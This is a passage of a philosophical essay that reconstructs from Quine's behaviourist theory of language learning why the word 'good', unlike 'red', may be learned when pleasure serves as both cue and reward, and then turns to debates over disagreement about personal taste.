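# Can the word 'good' be learned from approval and reward alone?

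## How can reward teach a child a word such as 'red'?

'Good' is an evaluative word. People use it to rate things such as soup, knives, excuses and one another, not only to describe them. On one simple account, other people teach a child the word through approval and reward. The child says 'good' at a suitable moment, somebody smiles, and the child says it again at a similar moment. W. V. Quine (1908–2000), an American philosopher who taught at Harvard, built a general theory of first words along these lines and treated 'good' as an unusual case. Understanding why it is unusual requires some familiarity with the ordinary case, for which his standard example is 'red'.

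The claim that reward can teach 'good' has weaker and stronger versions. A weak version is that reward can start a child off, so that the child says 'good' when given a biscuit but not after bumping a knee. A stronger version is that reward can bring the child to full command of the word, which includes sentences like 'It's a good knife, but I don't like it' and 'If the film is good, we'll stay'. A third version is that reward can produce moral use, where a speaker calls an act good even though the act pleases nobody present and leaves the speaker worse off in some way. A theory could explain how children start using the word without explaining full command or moral use.

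Quine meant his theory as science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he denied that philosophers have a separate standpoint from which to set standards for science, and he held every attempt at knowledge to the same standards of evidence. So his account of children's learning is a conjecture that facts about children could overturn. He also limited its scope, declining in *Word and Object* (Quine, 1960) to guess at the order in which children actually learn the parts of their language.

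### Babbling and reward

In reinforcement, a reward strengthens the behaviour it follows. Quine took this idea from the American behaviourist B. F. Skinner, along with the notion of operant behaviour, which is behaviour that no particular stimulus prompts. Skinner counted infants' babbling as operant. Parents can therefore wait until an infant happens to make a sound like a word, and then reward it.

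Quine's own example is 'Mama'. A baby babbles something like the word just as the mother's face comes near. The mother is pleased and rewards the baby, who from then on tends to make the sound when the face returns. The reward also strengthens the link between the response and whatever else was present, perhaps a sudden breeze and certainly the sound 'Mama' itself, which the baby heard itself make. Later breezes bring no reward, so that link fades. Adults continue to applaud when the baby hears 'Mama' and repeats it, because they enjoy what looks like mimicry, so the child learns both to name the face and to echo the word. The child learns to respond to hearing the word in the same way. If the father says 'Mama' and the child happens to turn towards the mother, the adults applaud the turn.

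This is ostensive learning, that is, learning a word by hearing or using it in the presence of what it applies to. 'Red' fits the same pattern if one pretends, as Quine does for simplicity, that people use it as a one-word remark on passing red things. Adults reward the child for saying 'Red' while looking at something red, and they discourage it when the child is looking at something else. (In real life, as he admits, people mostly say 'red' inside longer sentences or in reply to a question.)

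Quine allows that the reward may be nothing more than hearing other people use the same word in a way that matches the child's attempt. He also allows for an inborn liking for conformity. Defining reward this broadly makes the theory easier to believe, since parents don't give a sweet or a hug for every word, but it also makes the theory harder to test. Chomsky criticized Skinner on much the same grounds.

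### What the child must bring to the lesson

A reward attaches to one episode, and no later episode repeats it exactly. Suppose a child has been rewarded for saying "red" in front of a dozen different red things. Why should she say it when she sees a thirteenth red thing and not when she sees a blue one? Quine answers that she must already find some stimulations more alike than others before she has any language. Patricia Churchland's article *How Quine Perceives Perceptual Similarity* (1976) quotes his later statement that if all episodes were equally similar, any reinforced response would attach to every future episode.

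In 1960 Quine described this endowment as an innate quality space, in which the more two things differ, the farther apart they are, and he proposed a way to measure it. An experimenter rewards the child for saying 'Red' in front of crimson, discourages the child from saying it in front of yellow, and then shows pink and orange. If the child says 'Red' to the pink but not to the orange, crimson is closer to pink than to orange in that child's space. Hesitation and reaction time give further clues.

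The test in effect defines perceptual similarity as the degree to which a learner's behaviour shows that she treats two episodes as alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Willard Van Orman Quine* states the definition in comparative form. Episode A is more similar to B than to C, for a given learner, if A evokes a response that she acquired to stimulation like B's and not one that she acquired to stimulation like C's. "Like" here means physically similar, as when similar light reaches the retina or similar sound reaches the ear. The definition also applies to animals. Suppose an animal has learned to press a lever when it sees a circle but not when it sees three dots in a half-circle. If it then presses the lever for seven dots arranged in a ring, the ring is, for that animal, more similar to the circle than to the half-circle.

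This explanation risks being circular. If a child's responses are the only evidence of what she finds similar, then 'she said "red" because pink is similar to crimson for her' looks like a roundabout way of repeating that she said it. Churchland raises this difficulty for anyone who wants to explain a child's responses by similarity while keeping to behaviourist rules. Similarity does help explain her responses if the distances an experimenter measures with one word predict what the child will do with another, or with no word at all. The philosopher Donald Davidson, who read drafts of *Word and Object*, raised a related worry that the testing might itself create the distances that the tester then reports. Quine replied that one could set this worry aside if children gave much the same results whatever the order of the tests. He noticed that such a check can confirm only the parts of the similarity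 space that children share, and cannot test a way of finding things alike that belongs to one child only.

The child learns to say 'red' most readily for colours near those that earned a reward, and less readily for colours further away, with no sharp boundary. She is more likely to call a doubtful red 'red' when it is next to green. In a short piece on metaphor, Quine compared this process to making metaphors, because the child stretches the word to each new occasion that seems to her to resemble the old ones, until other people's behaviour shows her that she has stretched it too far.

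Quine (1969) says in *Natural Kinds* that to learn a word, a child needs the present circumstances to resemble past ones in which people used it, and the present utterance to sound like past utterances. She has to hear her father's 'red' and her own as the same word, despite the difference in pitch. In *Word and Object*, where he was thinking about teaching, Quine gives a different pair of requirements. The occasions for using the word must seem similar enough to the learner, from one day to the next, for her to generalise. Each occasion must also look similar enough from the teacher's position and the learner's for both to recognise it as an occasion for the word. Together, the essay and the book give three requirements: likeness across occasions, likeness of sound, and likeness between the two people's views of the same scene. The third is the most troublesome for words of taste.

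The sense of similarity can still change after birth. In a passage from the 1969 essay, reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine calls it an animal endowment, presumably a product of natural selection. He says it changes and multiplies as a person matures, and that some of the person's standards of likeness eventually come from scientific theory.

### A later version: 'To learn is to learn to have fun'

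The inventor of the quality space pointed out that it needs more than one measure of distance. No series of tiny steps leads from a sound to a colour, so each sense needs its own space. Even within sight, a single measure is not enough. A child learning 'ball' treats a red ball and a green ball as closer to each other than either is to a red kerchief, but when learning 'red', the same child groups the red ball with the kerchief.

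Quine (1973), in *The Roots of Reference*, rebuilt the theory. He opens the preface by remarking that there is relatively little mystery in how people learn to utter simple observational sentences and to assent to them when asked. The philosopher Laetitia Jemine (2021), in *La question de l'assentiment et du dissentiment dans l'œuvre de Quine*, notes that the quality space of the earlier book disappears and that the unit of learning becomes the episode, a stretch of experience that the child takes in whole. An episode leaves a trace in memory. Some of its elements are salient, meaning that they stand out, because they are bright or moving, match an earlier trace, or brought pleasure or displeasure. The more an element stands out, the stronger its trace, and a strong trace makes similar elements stand out next time.

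Pleasure motivates the child to learn, which Quine put in the slogan 'To learn is to learn to have fun'. When part of a pleasant past episode recurs, the child tries to make the present even more like that episode, and when part of an unpleasant one recurs, she tries to keep the present from becoming more like it.

Jemine illustrates the need for similarity with a child whom adults reward for saying 'red' to a red ball and correct for saying it to a blue one. Such a lesson might take several days. On Monday, a red ball rolls over the rug, a curtain stirs, and the child babbles something like 'red'. Her father laughs and claps. She remembers the bright moving ball, the sound she made and the clapping most strongly. On Tuesday, the curtain stirs again, but there is no ball. The scene is a little like Monday's, so she may try 'red'. Nobody reacts, and any link she had formed between the curtain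 and the word begins to weaken.

On Wednesday her father rolls a blue ball. Almost everything else is the same as on Monday, including the ball's shape and movement, the rug and her father. She repeats her part by saying 'red' and waits for the clapping. Her father says 'No, blue.' Her mistake was reasonable, because she couldn't have learned from Monday's episode whether the word went with balls or with red things.

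On Thursday she sees a red scarf, which has the same colour as Monday's ball but a different shape. If she says 'red', or repeats it after her father, he claps again. She now has two pleasant episodes that share a colour and one disappointing episode that shares a shape with the first. On Friday she sees a red cup and a blue cup. The red cup is more like the red ball and the red scarf taken together than it is like the blue ball, so she says 'red' for the red cup but not for the blue one. Quine replaces the separate spaces with this kind of comparison between one item and several others at once. In Jemine's example, a red rose is more similar to a red ball and a red scarf together than to a yellow rose. The child doesn't need a prior list of 'respects' such as colour and shape, because the episodes together show which respect matters. She may hesitate on Saturday when she sees an orange.

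A real child would need more trials than this, but the example shows that the clapping plays only a small part in the learning. It marks some episodes as worth repeating, but it can't make a red scarf look like a red ball to a child who doesn't already see the likeness.

The new version also handles imitation better. In Skinner's scheme, reward strengthens something the child has already done, so she must first do it by accident. In the 1973 scheme, the whole situation becomes attractive because it was pleasant. If the child heard a word during a pleasant episode and most of that episode recurs, she can complete it by saying the word herself. It matters less that an adult said the word the first time than that the word is the same. Jemine presents this as a move away from stimulus and response towards a more mental vocabulary of perception and pleasure, though Quine still wanted behavioural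 tests for both and hoped for an eventual physical explanation of them.

He conceded that the pleasure principle explains adults poorly, since they often meet a responsibility when they could be enjoying themselves, but he thought it a reasonable account of a child's first steps in learning.

### Why speakers end up agreeing about 'red'

Quine compared 'Red' with 'Ouch'. Adults teach children both words, but they judge the child's use of them on different evidence. An adult who approves a child's 'Red' looks at the object and receives much the same red light that prompted the child to speak. An adult who approves an 'Ouch' relies on a wince or a visible blow, because she doesn't feel the child's pain. This contrast holds only for typical lessons. Two people scorched by the same burst of flame could teach 'Ouch' much as one teaches 'Red', and someone may approve a 'Red' on indirect evidence.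 Still, 'red' seems the more objective word because teacher and learner usually have the same cue.

The word 'square' is another example. Several people looking at one tile from different chairs have differently shaped images of it on their retinas, and hardly any are square. A child could more easily learn a word for things that look square from where she sits, but nobody around her uses such a word, because people sitting elsewhere could not follow it. So she learns the more complicated rule that works for everybody. Colour words need less of this adjustment, but they still need some because reflections tint a red object a little differently from each side.

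The method can succeed even when teacher and learner perceive colours differently. Quine imagines a man who is colour-blind between red and green but has learned to say 'red' of roughly the right things. Where a person with normal vision relies on hue, this man has painfully learned to combine brightness, saturation, shape and setting, so that he calls fires, sunsets and boiled lobsters red, but not grass or unboiled lobsters. Quine compares speakers of a language to bushes clipped into identical elephants, with different twigs and branches underneath. A few trials are enough to produce agreement when people's senses of similarity match. Correction can still bring usage into line when they don't, but only because the people doing the correcting can see the colour and agree about it.

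'Red', used as a one-word remark, is what Quine called an observation sentence. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1992) defines this as a sentence that is true on some occasions and false on others, and on which speakers of the language can agree outright when they witness the occasion. 'It's raining' and 'That's a rabbit' are examples. 'Men are mortal' is not, because its truth doesn't vary with the occasion. A report of a private feeling doesn't qualify either, because other witnesses can't check it. 'Interest rates are rising', an example from Kemp (2022) in *Observation Sentences Revisited*, also fails, because what a person sees and hears at the moment has no regular connection with whether she accepts it.

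In Quine's philosophy, scientists check their predictions against observation sentences, which are also, in his phrase, the child's 'entering wedge' into language. A child can learn an observation sentence before she knows any other words because it must go with present stimulation. She can learn it from other people because witnesses must agree on it.

The most common reason a sentence falls outside the class is that it depends on collateral information, Quine's term for background knowledge, beyond the present scene, that affects whether a speaker accepts a sentence. Two competent speakers who differ in this knowledge can see the same scene and judge the sentence differently. In *Word and Object*, a chemist mixes the contents of two test tubes, sees a green tint and says 'There was copper in it'. A visitor who has never studied chemistry would agree that the mixture has turned green, but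 could not tell that there was copper in it. The chemist's remark depends on both what she sees and a body of theory that links green tints to copper compounds. Repeated approval in the presence of green test tubes would not teach the visitor that theory.

Kemp traces Quine's several attempts to define an observation sentence. In 1960 Quine tied such a sentence to a range of stimulations that would prompt assent to it, and he understood a stimulation as the firing of particular sensory receptors. But no two people share receptors, and there is no reason to expect one person's nerve endings to be laid out like another's. By 1981 he was defining the term for one speaker at a time, requiring that the same firing always lead that speaker to the same verdict. A sentence then counted as observational for a community if it was observational for each member. The philosopher Lars Bergström noticed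 in 1988 that this let in sentences to which different people assent in different situations. Quine had already met the problem in a fisherman's 'I just felt a nibble', which each angler can settle at once for himself but the group cannot settle together. His 1992 definition therefore directly requires agreement among the witnesses.

Kemp reports Quine's 1996 explanation of why people agree even though their nerves are so different. People expect similar experiences to be followed by similar events. Ancestors whose sense of similarity matched the regularities in their surroundings caught more prey and escaped more predators, and because their descendants share a common stock of genes, they now find roughly the same things alike. Quine called this a "pre-established harmony", a phrase he took from the philosopher Leibniz, with natural selection in the place of God. Kemp accepts that the harmony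 is real but prefers to replace the private range of stimulations with a "stimulus field" that different speakers can share. The argument from selection supports only a rough match, and it is most convincing for the kinds of similarity that survival depended on.

The parent contributes what Quine calls empathy, which neither nerves nor genes provide. To judge whether a child's 'red' is right, he says, the parent notes which way the child is facing and considers how the scene would look from there. He compares this to people's ability to recognise faces they couldn't draw or describe.

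### From reward to assent

Rewarding spontaneous remarks is a slow way to teach, because children seldom name colours unprompted, and adults do so even less. Quine remarks that people volunteer words in response to what they see too seldom for anyone to map their usage that way, so his own method relies on questions. One person utters a sentence as a query, and the other accepts or rejects it. He doubts that very small children can do this.

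Teaching speeds up once a child can answer yes-or-no questions. The father holds up a scarf and asks 'Red?', and the child has only to say yes or no. He can ask about hard cases, such as something orange, without waiting for the child to bring them up. The child can ask too, and learn from an adult's 'yes' what she used to learn from applause. These answers are informative because of a regularity that Quine states when discussing a linguist who is learning an unknown language from its speakers: a person will assent to a sentence in any circumstance in which he would volunteer it. The child's 'yes' to 'Red?' therefore reveals the same disposition as her unprompted 'Red', and the father can check for it whenever he chooses.

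Jemine says that assent and dissent eventually replace the conditioning with which the child began, and make the dispositions of a community's members more uniform. At first the child repeats a word because something pleasant followed it. Later she wants to find out whether other people would say it too, and a 'no' from an indifferent stranger is as useful as one from a parent. By this stage, as Quine says in *Word and Object*, she can learn words by mimicry instead of having to hit on them by accident, and she picks up new ones very quickly with little deliberate encouragement.

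### Chomsky's objections

In a 1959 review of Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that 'stimulus', 'response' and 'reinforcement' have definite meanings in experiments with rats and pigeons, but that Skinner had stretched them so far in applying them to speech that they no longer explained much. The charge also has some force against Quine's *Word and Object*, which appeared a year later. Quine counts other people's using a word as the child does as a possible reward, and he thinks it convenient that Skinner never listed what the rewards are. If whatever keeps a child talking counts as a reward, then 'children learn words through reward' could hardly turn out false. This objection doesn't undermine the theory's claim that the child must encounter the word, and other people's reactions to her use of it, in the presence of the things it applies to.

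Another objection, which Jemine attributes to nativists and to Chomsky in particular, is that the speech and behaviour around children contain too little information for anyone to work out a language by trial and reward. Yet children master one in a few years, including constructions and words they rarely hear. On this view, they must start with some inborn knowledge of how languages are built, a universal grammar.

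In 'Quine's Empirical Assumptions' (1969), Chomsky objected that the quality space in Quine's theory was far too loose a notion. If the space can have any dimension, it might have one on which two English sentences lie closer to each other than to a German sentence. A child could then acquire the concept 'sentence of English' from two or three examples, which is absurd as an account of learning. Chomsky also asked how an innate quality space differed from the innate ideas that empiricists reject. And if Quine allowed innate ideas, he was close to allowing the meanings he spent much of his career attacking.

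According to Jemine, Quine agreed that something is innate. Without a prior disposition to treat one stimulation as more like a second than like a third, there could be no habit, induction or conditioning, so every behaviourist needs it. But Quine rejected the idea of an innate grammar waiting in the child to be discovered. An experimenter can test the spacing of stimulations by watching what a child does, and training can alter it. Jemine's own answer to the example of the English sentences is that two of them may well sound more alike to a child than either sounds like German, but the child can hear that likeness without yet having the concept, and can still go wrong on unfamiliar cases and need correcting. On how much language reward can teach, Quine had claimed in 1960 only that Skinner's description was substantially true of a good part of the first learning of words.

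For 'red' this seems a fair defence. We don't need a universal grammar to explain why a child says 'red' on seeing a red scarf, and Chomsky's argument from quantity is about the later stages. But Quine makes two concessions. The first is that reward never works alone, because the child must already have a sense of which things are alike before the first reward arrives. The second, which he had made in *Word and Object* before Chomsky wrote against him, is that the method can teach only part of a language. A child can learn some words, such as 'sake' and the prepositions, only from the sentences in which they occur, since there is nothing to point at. And if children had only the sentences that they learn whole in the presence of things, plus those that they form by swapping one word learned this way for another, they could do little more than report what was in front of them. To speak about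 the past, or about copper in a test tube, they must also learn how sentences bear on other sentences.

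## Why does Quine think 'good' is learned differently from 'red'?

A child learning 'red' gets her cue and her reward from different sources. She can tell from a scarf's colour that the word applies, and her father's clapping makes the episode worth repeating. If she is learning 'good' while eating a ripe pear, her pleasure is both the cue and the reward. The pear pleases her, as did the other things she has heard people call good, and that pleasure makes her want the episode again.

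This argument is a reconstruction. Its premises come from the general theory of pleasure and similarity that Quine published in *The Roots of Reference*, not from a passage of his about 'good'. In the last chapter of *The Web of Belief* (1978), a short textbook that deals there with persuasion and evaluation, Quine and the philosopher J. S. Ullian explain how people train one another's tastes, but they don't give this argument.

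### The argument in steps

1. A child carries a word over from past episodes to new ones that she finds similar.
2. She does this because some of the past episodes were pleasant and she tries to make the present more like them.
3. When the word is 'red', the similarity lies in the colour, and the pleasure comes from other people's reactions. Either can change without the other. The ball stays red when nobody claps.
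4. The things that people around her call good, such as a pear, a swing and a warm bath, don't look, taste or feel alike. What they have in common, for her, is that they are pleasant.
5. So when the word is 'good', the pleasure that makes a new episode similar to the old ones is also the pleasure that made the old ones worth repeating. Similarity and reward coincide.
6. A red ball sends much the same light to everyone who looks at it, but a food that pleases one person may disgust another.
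7. Speakers who each follow their own pleasure will therefore apply 'good' to different things, while they go on applying 'red' to the same ones.

In Quine's 1973 theory, pleasure affects what a child finds alike even when she is learning 'red', because it helps make parts of an episode stand out. Jemine considers this an improvement on *Word and Object*, where Quine had to add the sense of similarity to Skinner's conditioning as a separate requirement. Pleasure may help a child notice a red ball, but she still sorts by colour. With 'good', she can sort only by pleasure, because the colours, shapes and flavours vary from one episode to the next.

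Quine's argument depends on his 1973 theory. A pear tastes the same whether or not the child says 'good', so its taste can't be the reward for saying the word that Skinner's scheme would require. In the 1973 theory, the pleasure doesn't have to result from her saying the word. If her father said 'good' while she ate a pear last week, she can make eating today's pear more like that episode by saying the word herself.

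The child still needs her father to learn the word, because eating the pear doesn't show her which sound to make. If he had said 'spoon' every time, she would have learned to say 'spoon'. He has to say 'good' when she seems to be enjoying herself, and with enough different pleasures that she doesn't take it for a word for fruit.

In *On the Nature of Moral Values* (1978), Quine describes a dog idling in front of a tree while a turnip lies on the ground behind it. The dog may not know the turnip is there, or he may not want a turnip, or both. Quine uses the example to show that motivation has two parts, belief and valuation. The same goes for a child who says nothing when her father holds up a red scarf. She may not have noticed the colour, or she may not care about applause today. Her father can find out which by offering a bigger reward. If she then says 'red', she had already seen the colour,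 and the bigger reward gave her a reason to say so without changing the colour of the scarf.

He can't run the same check on 'good'. If she says nothing about a plate of olives and he offers her a sweet for calling them good, she may well say it. But the sweet adds a pleasure of its own, and she uses 'good' for what pleases her, so he won't know whether she likes olives or sweets.

The contrast between 'good' and 'red' is a matter of degree, because people's pleasures are also partly alike. Quine expected people to perceive things much alike because of natural selection and, as Jemine reports, because people in one society learn to perceive in similar ways. Much of this applies to pleasure too. An infant who enjoyed nothing nourishing would have been at a disadvantage, and children in one family eat the same food. If the argument is right, people should agree about 'good' most where their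 pleasures are most alike, say about sugar or warmth on a cold day, and least about things like olives.

### Two children and five foods

Suppose two children, Nora and Tom, each try five foods. Each food gives each child a pleasure score from −5 (disgust) to +5 (delight), and a child calls a food good if the score is above zero. They live with a parent who has her own tastes. The figures are invented.

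| Food | Red? | Nora's pleasure | Tom's pleasure | Does the parent call it good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | Yes | +4 | +3 | Yes |
| Tomato | Yes | −2 | +3 | Yes |
| Banana | No | +3 | −1 | No |
| Green olive | No | −4 | −3 | Yes |
| Cheese | No | +2 | +4 | Yes |

The children agree about 'red' on all five foods. They agree about 'good' on three, since both like strawberries and cheese and both dislike olives. That 60 per cent agreement is hardly better than chance. Each child calls three of the five foods good, so if their tastes were unrelated they would still agree, on average, on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of foods. Chance agreement about 'red' would also be 52 per cent, because each child calls two of the five foods red.

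Suppose the parent now corrects the children according to her own taste. She smiles when a child calls a food she likes 'good', and frowns when a child says it of a banana, which she dislikes. If her approval has strength *a*, a child calls a food she likes 'good' when the child's own pleasure plus *a* is above zero, and a food she dislikes 'good' when that pleasure minus *a* is above zero.

With weak approval (*a* = 1) nothing changes, and the children still agree on three foods. At *a* = 2.5, Nora starts to call tomatoes good, and they agree on four. At *a* = 3.5 she stops calling bananas good, so they now agree about bananas, but Tom has started to call olives good and Nora hasn't. They still agree on only four foods, and they disagree about one they both dislike. At *a* = 5 they agree on all five, because both now just repeat the parent's verdicts.

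Agreement makes Nora's 'good' match her own pleasure less often. Before the corrections, it matched on every food. At *a* = 5, it matches on two, strawberries and cheese. Tom's tastes were closer to the parent's, and his 'good' still matches his pleasure on four foods.

In these sums, the coincidence of reward and similarity makes 'good' harder to correct than 'red'. A parent can correct 'red' with very little approval, because a child's enjoyment of strawberries gives her no reason to call them blue. A parent who corrects 'good' has to give enough approval to outweigh the child's pleasure in the food, or her lack of it. The parent can change Nora's verdict on tomatoes only if the approval is worth more than 2 points, and on olives only if it is worth more than 4.

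A parent could also approve of the child saying 'good' whenever the child is smiling, whether or not she likes the food herself. Nora and Tom would then each keep their own pattern and still agree on three foods. If Tom grew up with a different parent, strong approval from both parents would make the two children agree exactly as often as the two parents do.

Approval may change what the children enjoy as well as what they say. Quine and Ullian hold in *The Web of Belief* that people can train tastes, though they can't dispute them as they dispute beliefs. A viewer can come to like a painting after a critic points out parts she had missed. Repeated exposure can be enough without a critic. A beginner who notices that it is stylish to admire certain music may pretend to enjoy it, or imagine that she does, and come to enjoy it after enough listening.

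Quine and Ullian were writing about the arts, but something similar could happen with food. Suppose Nora calls tomatoes good to please her parent, eats a lot of them as a result, and after a year her score has risen from −2 to +1. Her word now matches her pleasure again, as well as her parent's word. Nobody could tell from her verdicts alone whether she had come to like tomatoes or still disliked them and was saying what her parent wanted to hear. To find out, the parent would have to leave her alone with the tomatoes and see whether she ate any.

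### 'Ouch' and 'good'

In *Word and Object*, Quine ranked 'Ouch' as less objective than 'Red', because the adult who approves a child's 'Ouch' doesn't feel the pain. 'Good' raises the same problem, since the parent doesn't share Nora's experience of tasting the pear. The way adults teach 'Ouch' therefore suggests how they could teach 'good'.

According to Quine, a child can learn a word for pain because pain, which nobody else can feel, is linked before any training to behaviour that everybody can see. People wince by instinct, so adults know when to reward the word. Once the child has learned it, she can use it for a pain in her bowels that shows no outward sign. 'Good' could start in the same way. Infants smile, smack their lips and reach for more, and adults can use these signs to time the word. Later the child can say it of a pleasure that doesn't show, such as a tune she is remembering.

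But with 'Ouch', the cue and the reward are separate. The child's cue for saying it is private, such as a burn on her finger. Other people control the reward, which comes afterwards, when someone comforts her. 'Good' is unusual because the pleasure of a pear is both cue and reward.

'Ouch' and 'good' also differ in what people take them to be about. If Nora burns her tongue on the soup and says 'Ouch', Tom doesn't contradict her by staying silent. If she says 'Good', Tom, who is eating the same soup, may well say 'No'. 'Good' is also often part of a longer sentence, but 'Ouch' can't be, which is why, as Quine points out, it barely belongs to the language.

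Quine thought that being objective helps a word survive, since words are social tools. He expected any common but subjective word to have some exceptional and valuable social function. He gave 'I' and 'you' as examples, and he thought 'Ouch' survives as a distress signal. He and Ullian later described a function that would suit 'good'. They say that to commend something a person has done is to urge the hearer to do the same if the occasion arises, and that to commend a product is more or less to urge the hearer to want it. A word that lets people influence what others do and want could survive much disagreement about what is pleasant. That function also gives parents a motive to correct a child's use of 'good' by their own taste, since a child who calls olives good may start to eat them.

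If "Good" is just a one-word remark on a taste, it isn't an observation sentence, because people who witness the same scene can disagree about it. Tom and Nora can share the plate, the light and all the relevant facts about the tomatoes and still give different verdicts. Collateral information explained why the chemist's remark about copper didn't qualify, but it doesn't explain this case, so more information about the tomatoes won't settle their disagreement.

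### If approval is pleasant, why doesn't 'red' mean 'pleasant'?

Every word that a child learns through approval leaves her with pleasant memories. People clapped when she called a ball 'red', and they clapped when she called a scarf 'red'. If pleasantness unites the episodes in which she learned 'good', it seems to unite the episodes in which she learned 'red' as well, so the argument doesn't identify anything special about 'good'.

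One possible reply is that the colour helps a child distinguish 'red' from other words, while the clapping doesn't. Both recur whenever she gets 'red' right, but the clapping also recurs with 'ball', 'dog' and 'Mama', so it can't help her choose between these words. When people say 'good', no colour or shape recurs, and pleasure is the one constant feature. 'Milk' is a harder case than 'red' because milk is often pleasant in itself, but people still call it milk when she is full and pushes the cup away.

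A better reply, I think, would look at the order of events, but it has to be put in terms of the child.

 

A child has to choose the word 'red' before anyone claps to reward her. When she says 'good' of a pear, she is already tasting it. Pleasure can therefore prompt her to say 'good', but it only follows her saying 'red'. This reply adds to Quine's theory, because in Jemine's account the child takes in each episode whole, and here she must also remember what came first within it.

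Adults complicate matters by saying 'Good!' to reward a child for using 'red' correctly. She is pleased and hears 'good', as she did with the pear, but now her pleasure comes from the adult's approval rather than from the thing in front of her. A real child probably remembers hearing 'good' in many episodes of both kinds, and the argument in its pure form covers only those in which the thing itself pleases her.

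Jemine discusses two problems that the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct qualities such as colours out of resemblances between whole experiences. The first is that resemblance alone can't separate two features that always occur together. The second is that things may resemble one another in a chain, each like the next, without sharing any one quality. Jemine thinks Quine can avoid both. A child's inborn standards would let her tell two colours apart even if she had only seen them together, and Quine doesn't need a quality that all the members of a group share, because he asks only whether a new thing is more like one group than another.

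These answers work less well for 'good'. At many family tables, a child enjoys eating her pudding and seeing her mother delighted at the same time. Unless she can tell these pleasures apart, she may learn to use 'good' for her mother's delight as easily as for her own enjoyment of the food. Chains of resemblance cause a different problem. She might extend 'good' from pears to apples because they look and taste rather similar, not because she enjoys them. Nora and Tom would then agree more often than the argument predicts, since they see much the same resemblances between fruits.

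An experimenter could adapt Quine's test with crimson and pink to find out whether a child applies "good" by pleasure or by looks. After the child has learned to call several foods good, including pears, the experimenter gives her a delicious food unlike any of them, and then a nasty one that looks just like a pear. If she goes by pleasure, then after tasting both she will call the unfamiliar food good but not the pear lookalike. If she goes by looks, she will do the opposite.

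### How could a child learn to say 'bad'?

The pleasure principle seems to make 'bad' impossible to learn, because a child who follows it avoids repeating any part of an unpleasant episode. Suppose her father said 'bad' last week as she bit into a lemon, and today she bites into another. Saying 'bad' would make today's episode more like last week's, so if she follows the principle, she should say nothing or something else. Yet children freely use words to complain about food.

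The objection that one short word adds too little likeness to matter would also count against the explanation of 'good', which relied on the child's saying a word to bring the present closer to a pleasant past. If the word adds enough likeness with the pear, it should also do so with the lemon.

The end of the unpleasant episode offers a more promising explanation. Suppose that last week her father saw her face, said 'Bad?' and took the lemon away, to her relief. Today she has the sour taste again. If she says 'Bad', she is copying the part of the episode that she liked, and he may take this lemon away too. Her speaking also brings about the relief, so this case fits even Skinner's stricter idea of reward. It resembles 'Ouch', where the child feels the pain and somebody else comforts her.

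This answer works only if adults act on the complaint. A father who says 'bad' in sympathy and then makes her finish the medicine gives her no relief that she would want to repeat. She could still learn the word later, once she can nod when he asks 'Is it bad?' On Jemine's reading, assent has replaced simple reward by that stage, and she no longer needs a pleasant memory to learn each word.

If relief teaches 'bad', then the cue and the reward are opposites, and reward and similarity don't coincide as they do with 'good'. But Nora and Tom disagree about 'bad' as often as about 'good'. If each calls a food bad when their own score for it is below zero, they again agree on three foods in five. So the coincidence can't explain why their uses diverge. They diverge because each child goes by a private reaction, and the two react differently to the same foods.

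The coincidence matters when somebody tries to correct a child's use of these words. A parent who wants to hear less of 'bad' can stop taking the olives away when the child says it, because she controls that relief. She can't do the same when the child calls bananas good, because they taste pleasant whatever she does. If the reconstruction is right, parents should find it easier to train a child out of 'bad' than out of 'good'.

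## If tastes differ, do people mean the same thing by 'good'?

Suppose Nora and Tom, now older and still disagreeing about tomatoes, are eating the same tomato soup. Tom says 'It's good', and Nora says 'No, it isn't'. If each of them learned to say 'good' when pleased, as Quine's theory suggests, then both are using the word as they were trained to. Each remark looks like a report about the speaker, and two such reports can't conflict, just as 'I'm cold' doesn't conflict with 'I'm not' from somebody in a thicker coat. Yet Nora said 'No', as if she were contradicting Tom, and neither of them would find that odd.

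Knowing what prompts people to use a word doesn't settle what they mean by it. In *Assessment Sensitivity*, the philosopher John MacFarlane (2014) gives a rule for using 'tasty' that learning from reward could produce: someone who knows first-hand how a food tastes calls it tasty if the flavour pleases her, and not tasty if it doesn't. He supposes that people acquired the concept by eating things they enjoyed while a parent said 'tasty!' But he points out that if everyone enjoyed the same things, speakers could follow this rule and still be talking about an objective property of the food.

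Much of the recent work is about 'tasty' and 'fun'. The linguist Peter Lasersohn leaves 'good' aside in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste* (2005) because, he says, it raises ethical questions that a theory of meaning should not have to answer first. But when Tom calls his soup good, he probably means much the same as 'tasty', so the arguments also apply to his use of 'good'.

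### 'Pleasant to me'

On the simplest view, 'good' means 'pleasant to me'. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson attributes to Thomas Hobbes a version in which 'good' means 'desired by me'. Modern versions compare such words to 'local'. A bar can be local to Berkeley but not to San Diego, and when someone says just 'a local bar', the context supplies the place. In the same way, the context would supply the person the soup pleases. This explains why Tom can speak with confidence after one spoonful. It also explains why people can say 'tasty for teenagers' but not, in the same sense, 'five feet tall for a teenager'.

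The trouble is Nora's 'No'. Stevenson (1963), in *Facts and Values*, a collection that reprints his essay of 1937 on the subject, translates such an exchange into Hobbes's terms. One speaker says that he desires the thing and the other replies that this isn't so, because *she* doesn't. They would be contradicting each other only through a muddle about pronouns. Lasersohn compares a woman who hears John say 'I'm a doctor' and answers 'No, I'm not a doctor!'

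A defender could say that Tom is speaking for everyone at the table. Nora's 'No' then makes sense, since she knows the soup doesn't please her. But Nora might speak first and say that the soup isn't good, and Tom might reply 'Oh yes, it is'. If the question was whether it pleases everyone present, Nora has already answered it, and Tom seems to be claiming to know her palate better than she does. If the question is only whether it pleases most people, a survey could settle the argument in Tom's favour. Lasersohn makes both points about roller coasters, and adds that a man who enjoys cataloguing his paper clips can call this fun while knowing that nobody else would enjoy it.

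Agreement causes difficulties too. MacFarlane imagines that Sam and Sal both like raisins, but neither thinks the other does. They seem to agree that raisins are tasty. Yet they don't agree that raisins please Sam, that raisins please Sal, or that raisins please them both.

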